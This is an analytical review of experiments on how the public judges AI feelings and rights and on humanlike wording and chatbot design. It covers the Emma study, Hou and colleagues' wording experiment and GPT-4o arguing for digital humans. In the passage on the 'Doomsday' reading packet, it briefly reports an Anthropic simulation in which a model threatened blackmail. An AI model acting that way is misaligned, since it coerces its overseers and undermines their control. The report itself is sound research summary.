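Ladak and Caviola's *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* tested whether people would believe that a very advanced AI has feelings, in five preregistered experiments with 3,455 participants in total. Caviola described the main one in *A Future with Digital Minds*, a PRISM podcast interview. More than 1,000 people, recruited to represent the US public, imagined that it was 2100 and they were meeting a new colleague, Emma, on a one-hour video call. Emma is warm, a little shy at first, and shares her life and dreams. Participants learn only afterwards that she is an AI designed to be indistinguishable from a human.

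Participants then rated Emma, ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human from 0 to 100 on how much each has "real feelings". According to Caviola's approximate figures, the human scored nearly 100, the chimpanzee a little less, the ant about 45 and ChatGPT about 10. Emma scored only slightly higher than ChatGPT.

Five other groups read versions that gave more reasons to believe Emma has feelings. Each version added one reason to the earlier ones, except the last, which replaced Emma's origin and body.

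| What the version adds | Average rating of Emma's feelings |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the single video call) | Just above ChatGPT |
| All experts agree that Emma is conscious | Between ChatGPT and the ant |
| Daily contact for a year and a strong emotional bond | Slightly higher, still below the ant |
| Emma is an exact digital copy of a human brain | Just below the ant |
| Emma has a robotic body indistinguishable from a human one | About the same as the ant |
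| Emma is a childhood friend whose neurons doctors gradually replaced with chips | Above the ant, but closer to it than to the chimpanzee |

The gradual replacement had the largest effect. Because the versions built on one another, the main experiment can't show the effect of a humanlike body or an emotional bond on its own. Readers of the second version were told to assume that every philosopher, neuroscientist and AI researcher agrees that Emma has real feelings, but on average they still rated her as having less feeling than an ant.

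*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar resistance. In its first study, 204 people on Prolific saw a photograph of a present-day robot or of a human. Some of those who saw a human were told that the person was an advanced humanoid robot. Participants felt less comfortable interacting with the supposed robot than with the human, though the photographs were the same. In interviews, many attributed their preference for humans to biology and said living beings have something robots lack, such as a soul or consciousness. In a later study, describing the robots as capable of consciousness made people more comfortable with them but didn't remove their worry about blurring the line between humans and machines.

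De Freitas and colleagues think people also deny minds to robots when it is convenient. In another of their studies, people who read that the robots worked in hazardous places were less inclined to think the robots could understand being harmed, and showed less moral concern for them. Meat-eaters similarly rate the animals they eat as less able to suffer. A film that shows robots doing dangerous jobs might therefore lower sympathy for them, even without portraying them negatively.

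### Averages that hide a split

The average ratings of Emma hide wide disagreement. Many participants rated the more advanced versions very low, and many rated them very high. An average of 40, for example, could come from 60% of people answering 10 and 40% answering 85. Ladak and Caviola conclude that public opinion could diverge sharply as AI systems become more humanlike. A portrayal that moved the average by a few points might do so by creating a committed minority.

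Other research seems to contradict this scepticism. The University of Waterloo reports that psychologist Clara Colombatto concluded that AI consciousness is already a reality for most of the public, and PRISM's interviewer puts the share of Americans who attribute some consciousness to chatbots at 67%. Caviola thinks the two results are compatible. Anyone who is slightly unsure will choose a number a little above zero, and so counts as attributing "some" consciousness. If 67% of people rated ChatGPT at 15 and the rest at 0, the average would be about 10, and a headline could accurately report either figure.

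### What a description leaves out

Pauketat and colleagues state as a fact that Corion feels pleasure when the breeze cools the room. No real portrayal can establish an AI's feelings this way. Viewers of *Ex Machina* have to decide whether Ava feels anything or is only pretending, and people who talk to a chatbot see only its words.

The Corion experiments therefore estimate how attitudes change once people accept that an AI has feelings, but not how many people would accept it. If a film raised belief in the character's feelings only a fifth as much as the description did, and concern for fairness rose in proportion, that concern would increase by about 0.08 points on the 7-point scale instead of 0.40. Experiments meant to predict the effect of a real portrayal should measure both the change in belief and the resulting change in attitude.

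Even in the Corion experiments, readers may not have believed in the AI's sentience as much as their ratings suggest. They rated Corion's sentience at 69, whereas Emma scored about 45 despite expert endorsement, a copied brain and a perfect humanlike body. The comparison is rough because the questions and samples differed. But readers who have just learned that Corion has moods may give it a high rating because the text says so, without believing it themselves. The question about Emma's "real feelings" asked more directly for readers' own judgment.

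*The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) discusses what such experiments can predict. The method, which Pauketat and colleagues say they followed, consists of running experiments on technologies that don't exist yet. Rahwan and colleagues see three main problems. First, people are poor at predicting their own feelings, even in familiar situations. Second, the real technology may differ from the description. About twenty years ago, for example, researchers asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve human thinking, but nanotechnology never developed in that direction. Third, society changes, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

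Short descriptions also leave readers to fill in the missing details from their own imagination, often with science fiction. One reader may picture Corion as HAL 9000 and another as Wall-E, so in effect they have read about different machines. More detail reduces this variation, but Rahwan and colleagues warn that richer simulations can create demand effects by making the researchers' own view of the future obvious.

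They advise researchers to study technologies that are at least at the stage of a small prototype. By that standard, a chatbot that expresses emotions is a good subject, unlike Emma. They also suggest breaking AI down into narrower applications. An experiment could, for instance, describe a companion app that tells its user it is lonely, without saying whether the app feels anything, and then ask readers what they believe and what rules they want.

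Caviola describes current attitudes toward sentient AI as probably malleable, because few people have considered the subject in depth. In the Sentience Institute's national survey, 69% of US adults supported a ban on sentient AI in 2023, but people who have never met a machine they believed to be sentient might answer differently if they did. Caviola still thinks early data are a useful baseline, and expects that some patterns, such as which groups disagree, may last even if the percentages change.

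### When people treat an AI well without believing in it

Another experiment that Caviola described to PRISM suggests that ratings of feelings may also be the wrong thing to measure. Caviola, Carter Allen and Joshua Lewis had a representative sample of Americans talk to a modified version of ChatGPT that claimed to be conscious and to suffer. Participants then played a three-round game. In each round, they could press a button to harm the AI, which earned them five cents and made it beg them to stop, or spare it and earn nothing extra. The researchers told them that, according to experts, nobody could rule out that the AI really suffered.

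Most participants rated the AI's capacity to suffer at or near zero, both before and after the game. But on average, participants pressed the harm button only about 1.4 times out of three, giving up more than half of the money on offer. When the researchers asked why, participants usually said that the AI probably couldn't suffer but that harming it was still wrong, or that they didn't want to be the kind of person who does that.

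Viewers in Küster and colleagues' study similarly wanted to protect the robot Atlas from a man with a hockey stick without attributing more mind to it. An experiment that varies only whether an AI has feelings can't detect this kind of concern, which may depend more on how the AI behaves and how others treat it. In the game, though, avoiding an unpleasant message cost only five cents. Someone who pays that to spare a chatbot may still vote against any law that protects it, particularly if the law would cost them more.

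## Experiments on humanlike language and humanlike chatbots

Pauketat and colleagues told readers outright what the assistant Corion could feel. Most writing about AI is vaguer. A journalist who writes that a chatbot "thinks" about a question may only mean that it takes a few seconds to answer. Critics argue that such language still misleads the public, making people overrate AI, trust it too much, and blame the machine for harm its makers caused.

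That argument concerns how people describe AI, not how companies build it. A chatbot with a name, a human face and a warm manner seems humanlike however newspapers describe it. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, call the wording "anthropomorphization by description" and the built-in features "anthropomorphization by design". An experiment on the effects of one is weak evidence about the effects of the other.

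### The same articles in two wordings

The most direct test of wording is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by Hou, Hao and colleagues. Between January and May 2026 they collected 900 responses on Prolific from US residents with no background in computer science or AI. They kept the 815 people who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

The researchers made reading packets of seven to eight pages from three published articles about large language models and three about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon. Each packet had two versions with the same facts. The humanlike version used verbs that normally apply to people and made the AI system the one that acts. The plain version replaced those verbs or presented the system as a tool, so "AI is crafting content" would become "AI is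 being used to produce content".

Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of human workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society, for a total of 13 outcomes. A fifth group read a packet about catastrophic risks from AI. The table shows the average change on the three outcomes with five-point scales, combining the packets on language models and recommendation systems.

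| Outcome | Humanlike wording | Plain wording | Catastrophic-risk packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | +0.12 | +0.09 | −0.40 |
| Safety testing works | +0.17 | +0.20 | −0.32 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.52 | −0.55 | −0.14 |

On each of these outcomes, the two wordings differed by only about 0.03 points.

### What the Bayes factors show

A p-value can't show that wording has no effect, because a sample that is too small can also give a non-significant result. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 8 in favour of no effect means the results would be eight times as likely if wording made no difference as they would be if it did. Someone who initially thought both possibilities equally likely should then put the chance of no effect at 8 in 9, or about 89%. By convention, a factor above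 3 is moderate evidence, one above 10 is strong, and one between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive.

With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with Bayes factors from 3.8 to 9.2. The exception was whether AI will match human teachers within 10 to 20 years, where the Bayes factor of 1.8 was inconclusive.

These numbers depend on how large the researchers assume a real effect would be. Hou and colleagues assumed it would typically be about an eighth of the scale's width, or half a point on a five-point scale, which is a lot to expect from a change of wording. In separate analyses of language models and recommendation systems, halving the assumed size cut the number of comparisons favouring no effect from 17 to 5 out of 26, and the other 21 were inconclusive. None favoured an effect under either assumption.

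The published Bayes factors imply a margin of error of roughly 0.12 points either way for the outcomes in the table. The experiment could therefore have missed a shift of a tenth of a point caused by humanlike wording, but a shift of a quarter of a point is very unlikely.

The result on responsibility bears most directly on the critics' argument. The plain packets often named companies as the ones acting. For instance, the passage on recommendation systems described algorithms "that companies use to make predictions". Yet people who read the plain packets didn't shift more blame to developers (a Bayes factor of 6.4 in favour of no effect).

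### The packet about catastrophic risk

Hou and colleagues included the fifth packet, "Doomsday", to check that one reading session could change opinions at all. The 97 people in that group read unedited excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* report on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and research by the AI company Anthropic in which a model threatened blackmail during a simulation. Afterwards, they had a worse view of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (a Bayes factor of about 37).

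Hou and colleagues call the result on loss of control inconclusive, but they probably understate the effect of the Doomsday packet, which was about catastrophe. The questions they asked after the reading were more extreme than those they asked before it. The first set included the mild statement that AI systems can influence people's opinions, while the second included the claim that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement therefore fell in every group, but by only 0.14 points in the Doomsday group and by about half a point in the others. Since all the groups had started at nearly the same level, the Doomsday group ended up about 0.4 points more worried about losing control than the others. Hou and colleagues compared this group only with its own earlier answers, which hid the difference.

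The change may partly be a demand effect, as with the risk articles in the news experiments, since the purpose of such a packet is obvious. But it shows that the questions could detect a change, which makes the null result for wording more credible.

Participants also described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, once before reading and once after. The Doomsday group used more humanlike phrases the second time. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but their Bayes factor of 2.67 is in the range they treat as inconclusive.

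### Product descriptions and the word "trustworthy"

Two earlier experiments tested whether wording affects trust. Inie and colleagues showed 954 people on Prolific eight pairs of invented products, such as two online tools for diagnosing illness. They randomly chose one product in each pair to describe in humanlike terms, described the other in plain terms, and asked people which they would trust more for their own use. Participants chose the humanlike description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices, or 51%. The result was also 51% when the question was which product would work better for its users. If we treat the choices as independent, the margin of error is about 1.4 points, so any advantage for humanlike descriptions would be small.

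People preferred the humanlike descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants, however, and both preferences remain statistically significant after a correction for testing eight pairs. For drones, people preferred the plain descriptions in the first of two studies but not in the second, which used a different type of humanlike wording. The comments suggest that many participants were thinking about what could go wrong. One would sooner trust AI "to transport goods than people". As in the experiment on pairs of artificial beings, the forced choice doesn't measure how favorably people viewed the products overall, and some participants who distrusted both picked the less dangerous one.

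In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) had 478 online participants read guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI" and then judge three scenarios involving AI that assists drivers. Philosophers often object to calling AI trustworthy, because trusting someone usually implies expecting goodwill. The label made no significant difference to how much people blamed the AI (3.50 against 3.52 on a 5-point scale), how confident they felt about using it, or their overall acceptance of it.

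Reading about trustworthy AI did affect two beliefs. People who had read about it were slightly more inclined to think that learning to use automotive AI would be easy, though this result was only just significant (p = 0.048). They were also more inclined to agree that such technologies "care about our well-being", with odds of a higher rating about 1.6 times as great. Believing that a car's software cares about people is close to what the critics fear. However, the guidelines for trustworthy AI stated that such systems "should care about ethical norms", so participants may only have been repeating what they had just read, a problem Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge.

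### When the description makes a claim

Humanlike descriptions do seem to change beliefs when they make claims about what AI is. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues assigned 470 US adults to watch either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

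People who watched the companion video attributed more of these capacities to language models than the other groups did. The other two videos did not change these beliefs. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern nine months later with 604 people. In that second study, people who watched the machine video were also less likely to rely on a model's answer when it contradicted itself.

The videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion, and differed in one section. The companion video presented language models as potential social partners with intentions, while the machine video explained how they produce text. Participants therefore saw different claims, whereas those in the experiment by Hou and colleagues saw the same claims in different words, which probably explains why the two experiments disagree. For the same reason, the companion video is better evidence of the effect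 of advertisements for AI companions than of the effect of news reports that say a model "learns".

Machine-like descriptions can also imply claims about AI. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026), 862 German adults read a news article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version stressed progress and the other risks. Each version came in three forms, which described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neither way. Participants then rated their trust in AI on a 7-point scale. The table uses the published regression to show how much higher each group's trust was than that of people who read the risk article with neither description.

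| | Neither description | Warm and empathetic | Precise and objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article stressing risks | 0 | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Article stressing progress | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

Calling the chatbot precise and objective raised trust by nearly half a point when the article was about risks, but not when it was about progress. The warm description made less difference, and its effect was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Silva Luna and colleagues think that readers of the risk article needed reassurance, while readers of the progress article were already reassured.

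The machine-like description raised trust more, which counts against the claim that humanlike wording makes people trust AI too much. But "precise" and "objective" are also compliments. An equally machine-like description of the chatbot as rigid and literal-minded would probably have had a different effect.

### Does humanlike wording mislead people?

The evidence against some of the critics' predictions is better than the evidence against others. Fairly good evidence suggests that reading humanlike wording once doesn't make people blame the machine instead of its makers, or worry much more about losing control of it. Nor does it generally make people trust a product more. The evidence is more mixed on whether it makes them overrate AI's abilities. Answers about whether AI will match human doctors favoured no effect, but answers to the same question about teachers were inconclusive. People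 who watch or read an explicit claim that AI has intentions or cares about them may well believe it.

Hou and colleagues don't rule out harm from wording. They point out that they measured opinions within a single session, while people read about AI week after week, and that even a small shift could matter if it reaches a whole population or affects important decisions. If a year of humanlike headlines raised people's estimate of AI's abilities by a fifth of a point, a 38-minute session, the average in this experiment, would show almost nothing.

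Their participants had also encountered this language long before the experiment. About 89% had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and many had probably read for years about AI that "learns" and "understands". Half an hour of plain wording is unlikely to undo the effects of that exposure.

This reply is reasonable, but it could be used to dismiss any null result from a short experiment, so it needs its own test. A news app could reword its AI stories for half of its readers for six months and then survey both groups. Until then, the claim that repeated humanlike wording misleads the public is a plausible guess. Writers may still prefer plain wording because it is more accurate, and Dorsch and Deroy's results suggest that a company would lose little by calling its AI reliable instead of trustworthy.

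### Kai and InfoBot

In a second experiment, Silva Luna and colleagues had 868 participants, also German, read an article about AI and labour shortages and then ask a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. Half of them talked to Kai, which had a human avatar and a warm style. The other half talked to InfoBot, which had a picture of a chip and gave short, factual answers.

People who talked to Kai felt more of a personal connection with their chatbot than people who talked to InfoBot did, by 0.54 points on a 7-point scale (about half a standard deviation). They trusted it 0.15 points less, but that difference was not significant.

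Silva Luna and colleagues explain this with social presence, the feeling of dealing with a responsive person. Kai produced more social presence, and people who felt more of it reported more trust, which gives an indirect effect of +0.26 points. If the total effect is −0.15, something else about Kai must have lowered trust by about 0.4 points, perhaps because some people find a chatty machine less serious. The researchers randomised only the chatbot's design, not social presence, and the chain that Appel and colleagues calculated for *Robot and Frank* has the same limitation. People who already trusted AI may have been quicker to feel social presence.

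Data quality is another concern in both German experiments. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, but that would have removed about three-quarters of the participants. They raised the limit to five blocks before analysing any data. Some participants who gave identical answers may have held consistent views, but others were probably clicking through the survey, which would make any real effect look smaller.

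### Chatbots in ten countries

A much larger study of chatbot design supports the result on trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 3,500 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own languages for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food.

In the first experiment, 1,100 people used the same chatbot, and 75% rated it as conscious or somewhat conscious, although the researchers had instructed it not to claim human traits. But when the researchers asked an open-ended question about what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People wrote about how well the conversation flowed (32%), whether it understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Most participants may have had no opinion about the chatbot's consciousness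 until the researchers asked for one.

The second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, varied two sets of chatbot features. With the humanlike set, the chatbot had a name, a human emoji, an informal tone and uneven response times. With the sociable set, it showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. Participants got both sets, one set or neither.

The chatbot with both sets of features seemed more humanlike than the plainest one, by 0.39 points on a 5-point scale, but not significantly more conscious, intelligent or competent. People wrote more messages to it (d = 0.25) but did not trust it more. The researchers measured trust with a game for real rewards, in which participants could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot. The two groups entrusted almost identical amounts (d = 0.002), and a further test ruled out a difference as large as d = 0.2.

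Results varied by country. Brazilians who used a more humanlike chatbot reported more trust in AI, while Japanese participants who used the version with a name and informal tone reported less. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues present these comparisons as exploratory. They conclude that humanlike design is not risky in itself and that rules should account for culture. They all did the work at Google Research, and Google has an interest in that conclusion because it sells chatbots. The experiment also involved only text and harmless topics, and the researchers acknowledge that people asking for medical advice or emotional support might react differently.

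### Seeing feelings in a chatbot and trusting it

Trust may have stayed flat because people who think a chatbot has feelings don't necessarily think it is reliable. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 US adults to compare the populations of two countries. Participants then saw an answer they believed came from ChatGPT and could change their own. The answers actually came from earlier participants, so the researchers could control how accurate the answers were. When the answer they saw differed from their own, participants switched 58% of the time.

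People who rated ChatGPT higher on intelligence took its advice more often, while people who rated it higher on feelings took it slightly less often. Those who rated it as more conscious said they trusted it more in general (r = 0.25) but were no more likely to follow its advice (r = −0.10). How much people say they trust a chatbot can therefore differ from how much they rely on it.

These are correlations, and the task was factual. Someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings might ignore its answer about the population of Colombia but still follow its advice about a divorce.

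The consciousness ratings also fit Caviola's explanation of why so many people seem to think chatbots are conscious. In this sample, 57% gave ChatGPT some chance of being conscious, but the median rating was only 6 on a scale from 1 to 100.

According to the review *AI and Consciousness* (2026), few studies have directly tested which features make a chatbot seem conscious. It cites a small Korean study in which participants judged samples of chatbot conversation. Chatbots seemed more conscious when they reflected on their own thinking or expressed emotion, and less conscious when they displayed knowledge. If that holds elsewhere, a chatbot could become friendlier and more fluent, as in the ten-country experiment, without seeming more conscious.

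### Four weeks of conversation

Repeated exposure seems to matter when people talk to a humanlike chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have lived experiences and showed an interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

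After four weeks, the warm versions had raised people's belief that AI is conscious by 4.9 points, compared with a nonsignificant 0.9 points after a single conversation. Ratings in the study generally ran from 0 to 100, so even the larger effect is small. But a one-off experiment would have missed it, and Hou and colleagues suspect that wording might also have effects that such experiments miss. This result doesn't show that they are right, because the participants talked to an AI that behaved like a person rather than reading about one.

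In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Yet they reported more sadness at the end of conversations with the warm versions, and this difference grew over the month. The moderately warm versions were the most appealing and created the most attachment, so companies that want loyal users have a reason to build them. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models became steadily more relationship-seeking over that period.

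The experiments in this section don't establish how humanlike language or humanlike chatbots affect support for AI rights or restrictions. The wording experiments didn't measure support for either, and the chatbot experiments mainly measured trust, attachment and beliefs about the machine. A person who feels sad when a conversation ends might want the chatbot protected or a law to stop companies from making people feel that way.

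## Experiments in which someone argues for AI rights

Unlike the studies of warm chatbots, some experiments give people explicit reasons to grant AI rights or moral concern, then measure whether their views change. Only a few such studies exist, and the latest is from 2024. Experiments on other moral and political questions, most from 2026, give some idea of how much of the change would persist outside a survey.

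### Eleven rights and four messages

In 2016, a draft report for the European Parliament suggested that advanced robots could become "electronic persons" with their own rights and obligations. The resolution Parliament adopted in 2017 kept the idea of electronic persons but dropped the phrase about rights and obligations. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) studied what ordinary people thought of the idea and whether correcting common misconceptions would change their minds.

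The participants were 1,270 Americans recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They rated statements about 11 rights that future robots or AI programs might hold, spent an average of 98 seconds reading six to nine cards carrying one of four messages, and then rated the statements again. In the table, answers range from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the changes are rounded separately.

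| Right | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from cruel treatment | +0.17 | +0.21 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Freedom of speech | −0.39 | −0.18 | +0.21 |
| Copyright | −0.39 | −0.25 | +0.14 |
| Privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 | +0.17 |
| Payment for work | −0.80 | −0.51 | +0.29 |
| Nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 | +0.29 |
| Free choice of occupation | −0.74 | −0.54 | +0.20 |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | −0.55 | +0.28 |
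| Entering contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 | +0.29 |
| Holding assets | −0.98 | −0.66 | +0.32 |
| Life (not being switched off) | −0.96 | −0.67 | +0.30 |

Participants opposed every right except protection from cruelty. After reading the cards, they still did on average, but less firmly. About 17% of those who opposed AI rights overall at the start supported them overall at the end.

The main misconception Lima and colleagues wanted to correct was that only humans can hold rights. The most effective cards gave examples of non-humans that already hold rights, such as companies and New Zealand's Whanganui River (a change of 0.44 standard deviations across all the rights). Cards explaining that the law doesn't reserve legal personhood for humans had the next largest effect (0.28). Telling people that scholars disagree about what an entity needs to qualify had little effect (0.14), as did reminding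 them that women, slaves and children have had fewer rights than other people (0.13).

### What the cards changed

The study had no control group, so part of the change may be a demand effect. Participants answered the same questions a few minutes apart, after reading a message that plainly favored one side. People who guessed that the cards were meant to win support for robot rights would raise their ratings across the board, which is the pattern in the table. Lima and colleagues think this bias was minimal, partly because they wrongly assume it would have moved answers in inconsistent directions.

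Comparing the messages with each other is safer, since everyone read a message and answered twice. The cards about companies and rivers raised support by 0.28 points (about 0.3 standard deviations) more than the cards about women, slaves and children. This difference would understate the best message's effect if the weakest message also had a real effect, and overstate it if the examples of companies and rivers made the researchers' purpose more obvious.

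It is less clear that the cards made anyone care more about AI. The cards on companies and rivers had their largest effects on the rights to sue and be sued (+0.60), enter contracts (+0.58) and hold assets (+0.55), all of which companies have. Being able to sue a robot helps the person it injures, and Lima and colleagues included the right to hold assets because a court could then fine a robot. Someone could accept all three rights as legally useful without thinking that a robot's interests matter.

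Even support for protecting robots from cruelty is ambiguous. Lima and colleagues took that right from the legal scholar Kate Darling, who argued for it because people who abuse robots may come to abuse people. Participants' support was at least 0.39 standard deviations lower at the first rating when the statement said that robots should have a *right* against cruel treatment. Lima and colleagues conclude that people disapprove of cruelty to robots but don't see a right as a reasonable remedy.

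Wording mattered about as much as argument elsewhere too. Participants agreed more with "valid contracts can have robots as parties" than with statements that made the robot the subject (by at least 0.46 standard deviations at the first rating), while the four messages together moved support for contracts by only 0.22. But no single style of wording always got the most support. "No one should be able to turn off or kill robots" attracted less support than a plainly stated right to life. Campaigners who want to show a gain in support for AI rights therefore need to ask the question in the same words both times.

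Lima and colleagues repeated the study with 164 people who resembled the US population in age, gender and region. This sample ranked the rights in a similar order to the first, with a rank correlation of 0.86 before the cards and 0.66 after. But with about 40 people per message, it was too small to confirm that the messages work on the general public.

### GPT-4o argues for digital humans

A later experiment replaced the cards with a chatbot that could answer objections, and measured moral concern instead of views on law. In 2024, researchers recruited 400 US adults on Prolific, matched to the population by age, gender and politics, and kept 397. Participants read about "digital humans", computer simulations of a person's whole body and brain, which were described as having exactly the same capacity to suffer as biological humans. They then rated digital humans and chimpanzees on three scales,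 on which 100 meant the same as a typical human.

Each participant then had a four-round conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned it to argue that harming either a digital human or a chimpanzee is as bad as harming an ordinary person. Afterwards, participants rated both beings again. The table shows the ratings of the being they had discussed.

| Rating (0–100) | Before | After | Published d |
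|---|---|---|---|
| Digital humans: how bad it is to harm one | 44.4 | 56.9 | 0.59 |
| Digital humans: capacity to suffer | 53.7 | 63.7 | 0.48 |
| Digital humans: intelligence | 76.6 | 80.3 | 0.30 |
| Chimpanzees: how bad it is to harm one | 83.9 | 87.6 | 0.36 |
| Chimpanzees: capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 90.0 | 0.21 |
| Chimpanzees: intelligence | 57.2 | 64.5 | 0.37 |

A rise of 12.5 points in the harm rating is large for a conversation of four exchanges. However, the published d of 0.59 overstates the effect relative to other results, because it is based on changes in people's ratings, which usually vary less from person to person than the ratings themselves. Dividing the 12.5 points by the spread of the first ratings (36.1) gives about 0.35, a fairer figure to compare with the experiments on news articles or on Corion.

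GPT-4o changed ratings of harm to chimpanzees much less than ratings of harm to digital humans, but a ceiling effect could account for the whole difference. People had already rated harm to chimpanzees at nearly 84 out of 100, so that rating could rise by only 16 points. It rose by 3.7, or 23% of the possible increase. The rating for digital humans rose by 12.5 of a possible 55.6 points, or 22%. The researchers mention this ceiling as one possible explanation, so the weaker chimpanzee result may not mean that views on digital minds are easier to change than views on animals.

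### Beliefs about suffering

Participants read that digital humans could suffer exactly as much as anyone else, yet they initially rated digital humans' capacity to suffer at 53.7 on average, far below the 87.3 they gave chimpanzees. Readers in the Emma experiments resisted the digital copy of a human brain in much the same way. The ratings also varied widely, which fits the split that Ladak and Caviola found.

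The more participants thought a being could suffer, the worse they thought it was to harm it. Each extra point on the suffering scale was associated with 0.65 more points on the harm scale, compared with 0.12 for each point of perceived intelligence. If these relationships are causal, the 10-point rise in perceived suffering would account for about 6.5 points of the 12.5-point rise in the harm rating, and the rise in perceived intelligence for less than half a point. Most of what participants wrote to GPT-4o was also about whether the being could suffer. The researchers conclude that people discount digital humans mainly because they doubt that a computer can feel, and to a lesser degree because they think digital beings matter less regardless of what they feel.

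That would be good news for advocates, since a factual doubt is probably easier to remove than a prejudice. The evidence is only suggestive, because participants gave all three ratings together, and someone who had decided to be generous to digital humans could have raised all three. According to the published estimates, beliefs about suffering accounted for 5.92 points of the change in concern for chimpanzees and 0.60 points for digital humans. But the harm rating for chimpanzees rose by only 3.7 points in total, so the two figures may have been swapped.

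### Demand effects in the digital-human study

After the conversation, participants saw their original answers on the screen and were told to change them only if their view had changed. This prevents accidental changes, since nobody has to remember what they answered, but it also makes the purpose of the study obvious. After four rounds with a polite opponent, a participant may raise a rating by ten points out of courtesy. The researchers say that demand effects are likely to explain some or much of the change.

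They partly guarded against this by comparing, for each being, people who had discussed it with people who had discussed the other one, and subtracting the second group's change from the first group's. This removes any shift caused by answering the same question twice. It can't remove the pressure to agree with an argument one has just heard, because the comparison group heard no argument about that being.

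The researchers planned to question the same participants again about a month later, but no follow-up results appear to have been published. They also didn't have GPT-4o argue the other side. If a conversation against moral concern for digital humans lowered the rating by 12 points, the first result would mean that people have no settled opinion, and it would be of little use for predicting which way opinion is likely to go. The study also didn't ask about legal rights or bans, so it can't show whether people who came to think harming digital humans was worse would want them protected by law or never created.

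### Who makes the argument

Participants rated GPT-4o 6.4 out of 7 for respectfulness, although listeners might suspect a chatbot of self-interest when it argues for digital beings. Those who found it more respectful and understanding changed their harm ratings more, but they may have liked it more because they were coming to agree with it.

In *Attitudes, Prior Interaction, And Petitioner Credibility Predict Support For Considering The Rights*, Spence, Edwards and Edwards (2018) had either a human or Pepper, a humanlike robot, ask people to sign a petition about robot rights. People who found the petitioner more credible were more likely to agree to sign, but whether the petitioner was human made no significant difference. Negative attitudes toward robots and previous interaction with robots also predicted who agreed.

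This study is unusual in the field because it asked about behaviour, and agreeing to sign a petition is closer to political action than moving a slider. But participants formed their own impressions of credibility, and people who already sympathise with robots may find anyone who speaks up for them more credible. To test whether credibility increases signatures, researchers would have to make some petitioners more credible than others, for instance by giving them relevant expertise. The effect might be small, since the average reader remained unconvinced that Emma could feel even when all the experts agreed that she could.

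On other subjects, AI is now more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which participants debated by text with a person or an AI, without knowing which. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, so merely talking to a chatbot couldn't explain the results. The digital-human study would have been stronger with such a group.

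The choice of model also matters. In a side experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), one conversation about a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations when the chatbot ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 when it ran on Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-4o is old by 2026 standards, and a current model might argue the case for digital humans better.

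### Whether the change lasts

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version reasoned from rules that no one may break, the other from whatever produces the most well-being overall. Participants answered again alone two weeks later. If they had changed their answers only to be agreeable, which psychologists call public compliance, the change should mostly have disappeared by then.

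Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the second version gave more weight to overall well-being than the others (d = 0.98). Two weeks later the gap was still 0.73, while the gap in attachment to rules had shrunk from 0.90 to 0.53. Lyu and colleagues take this as evidence that participants had internalised the arguments. It is fairly good evidence, though participants saw the same dilemmas each time and some may have remembered their earlier answers.

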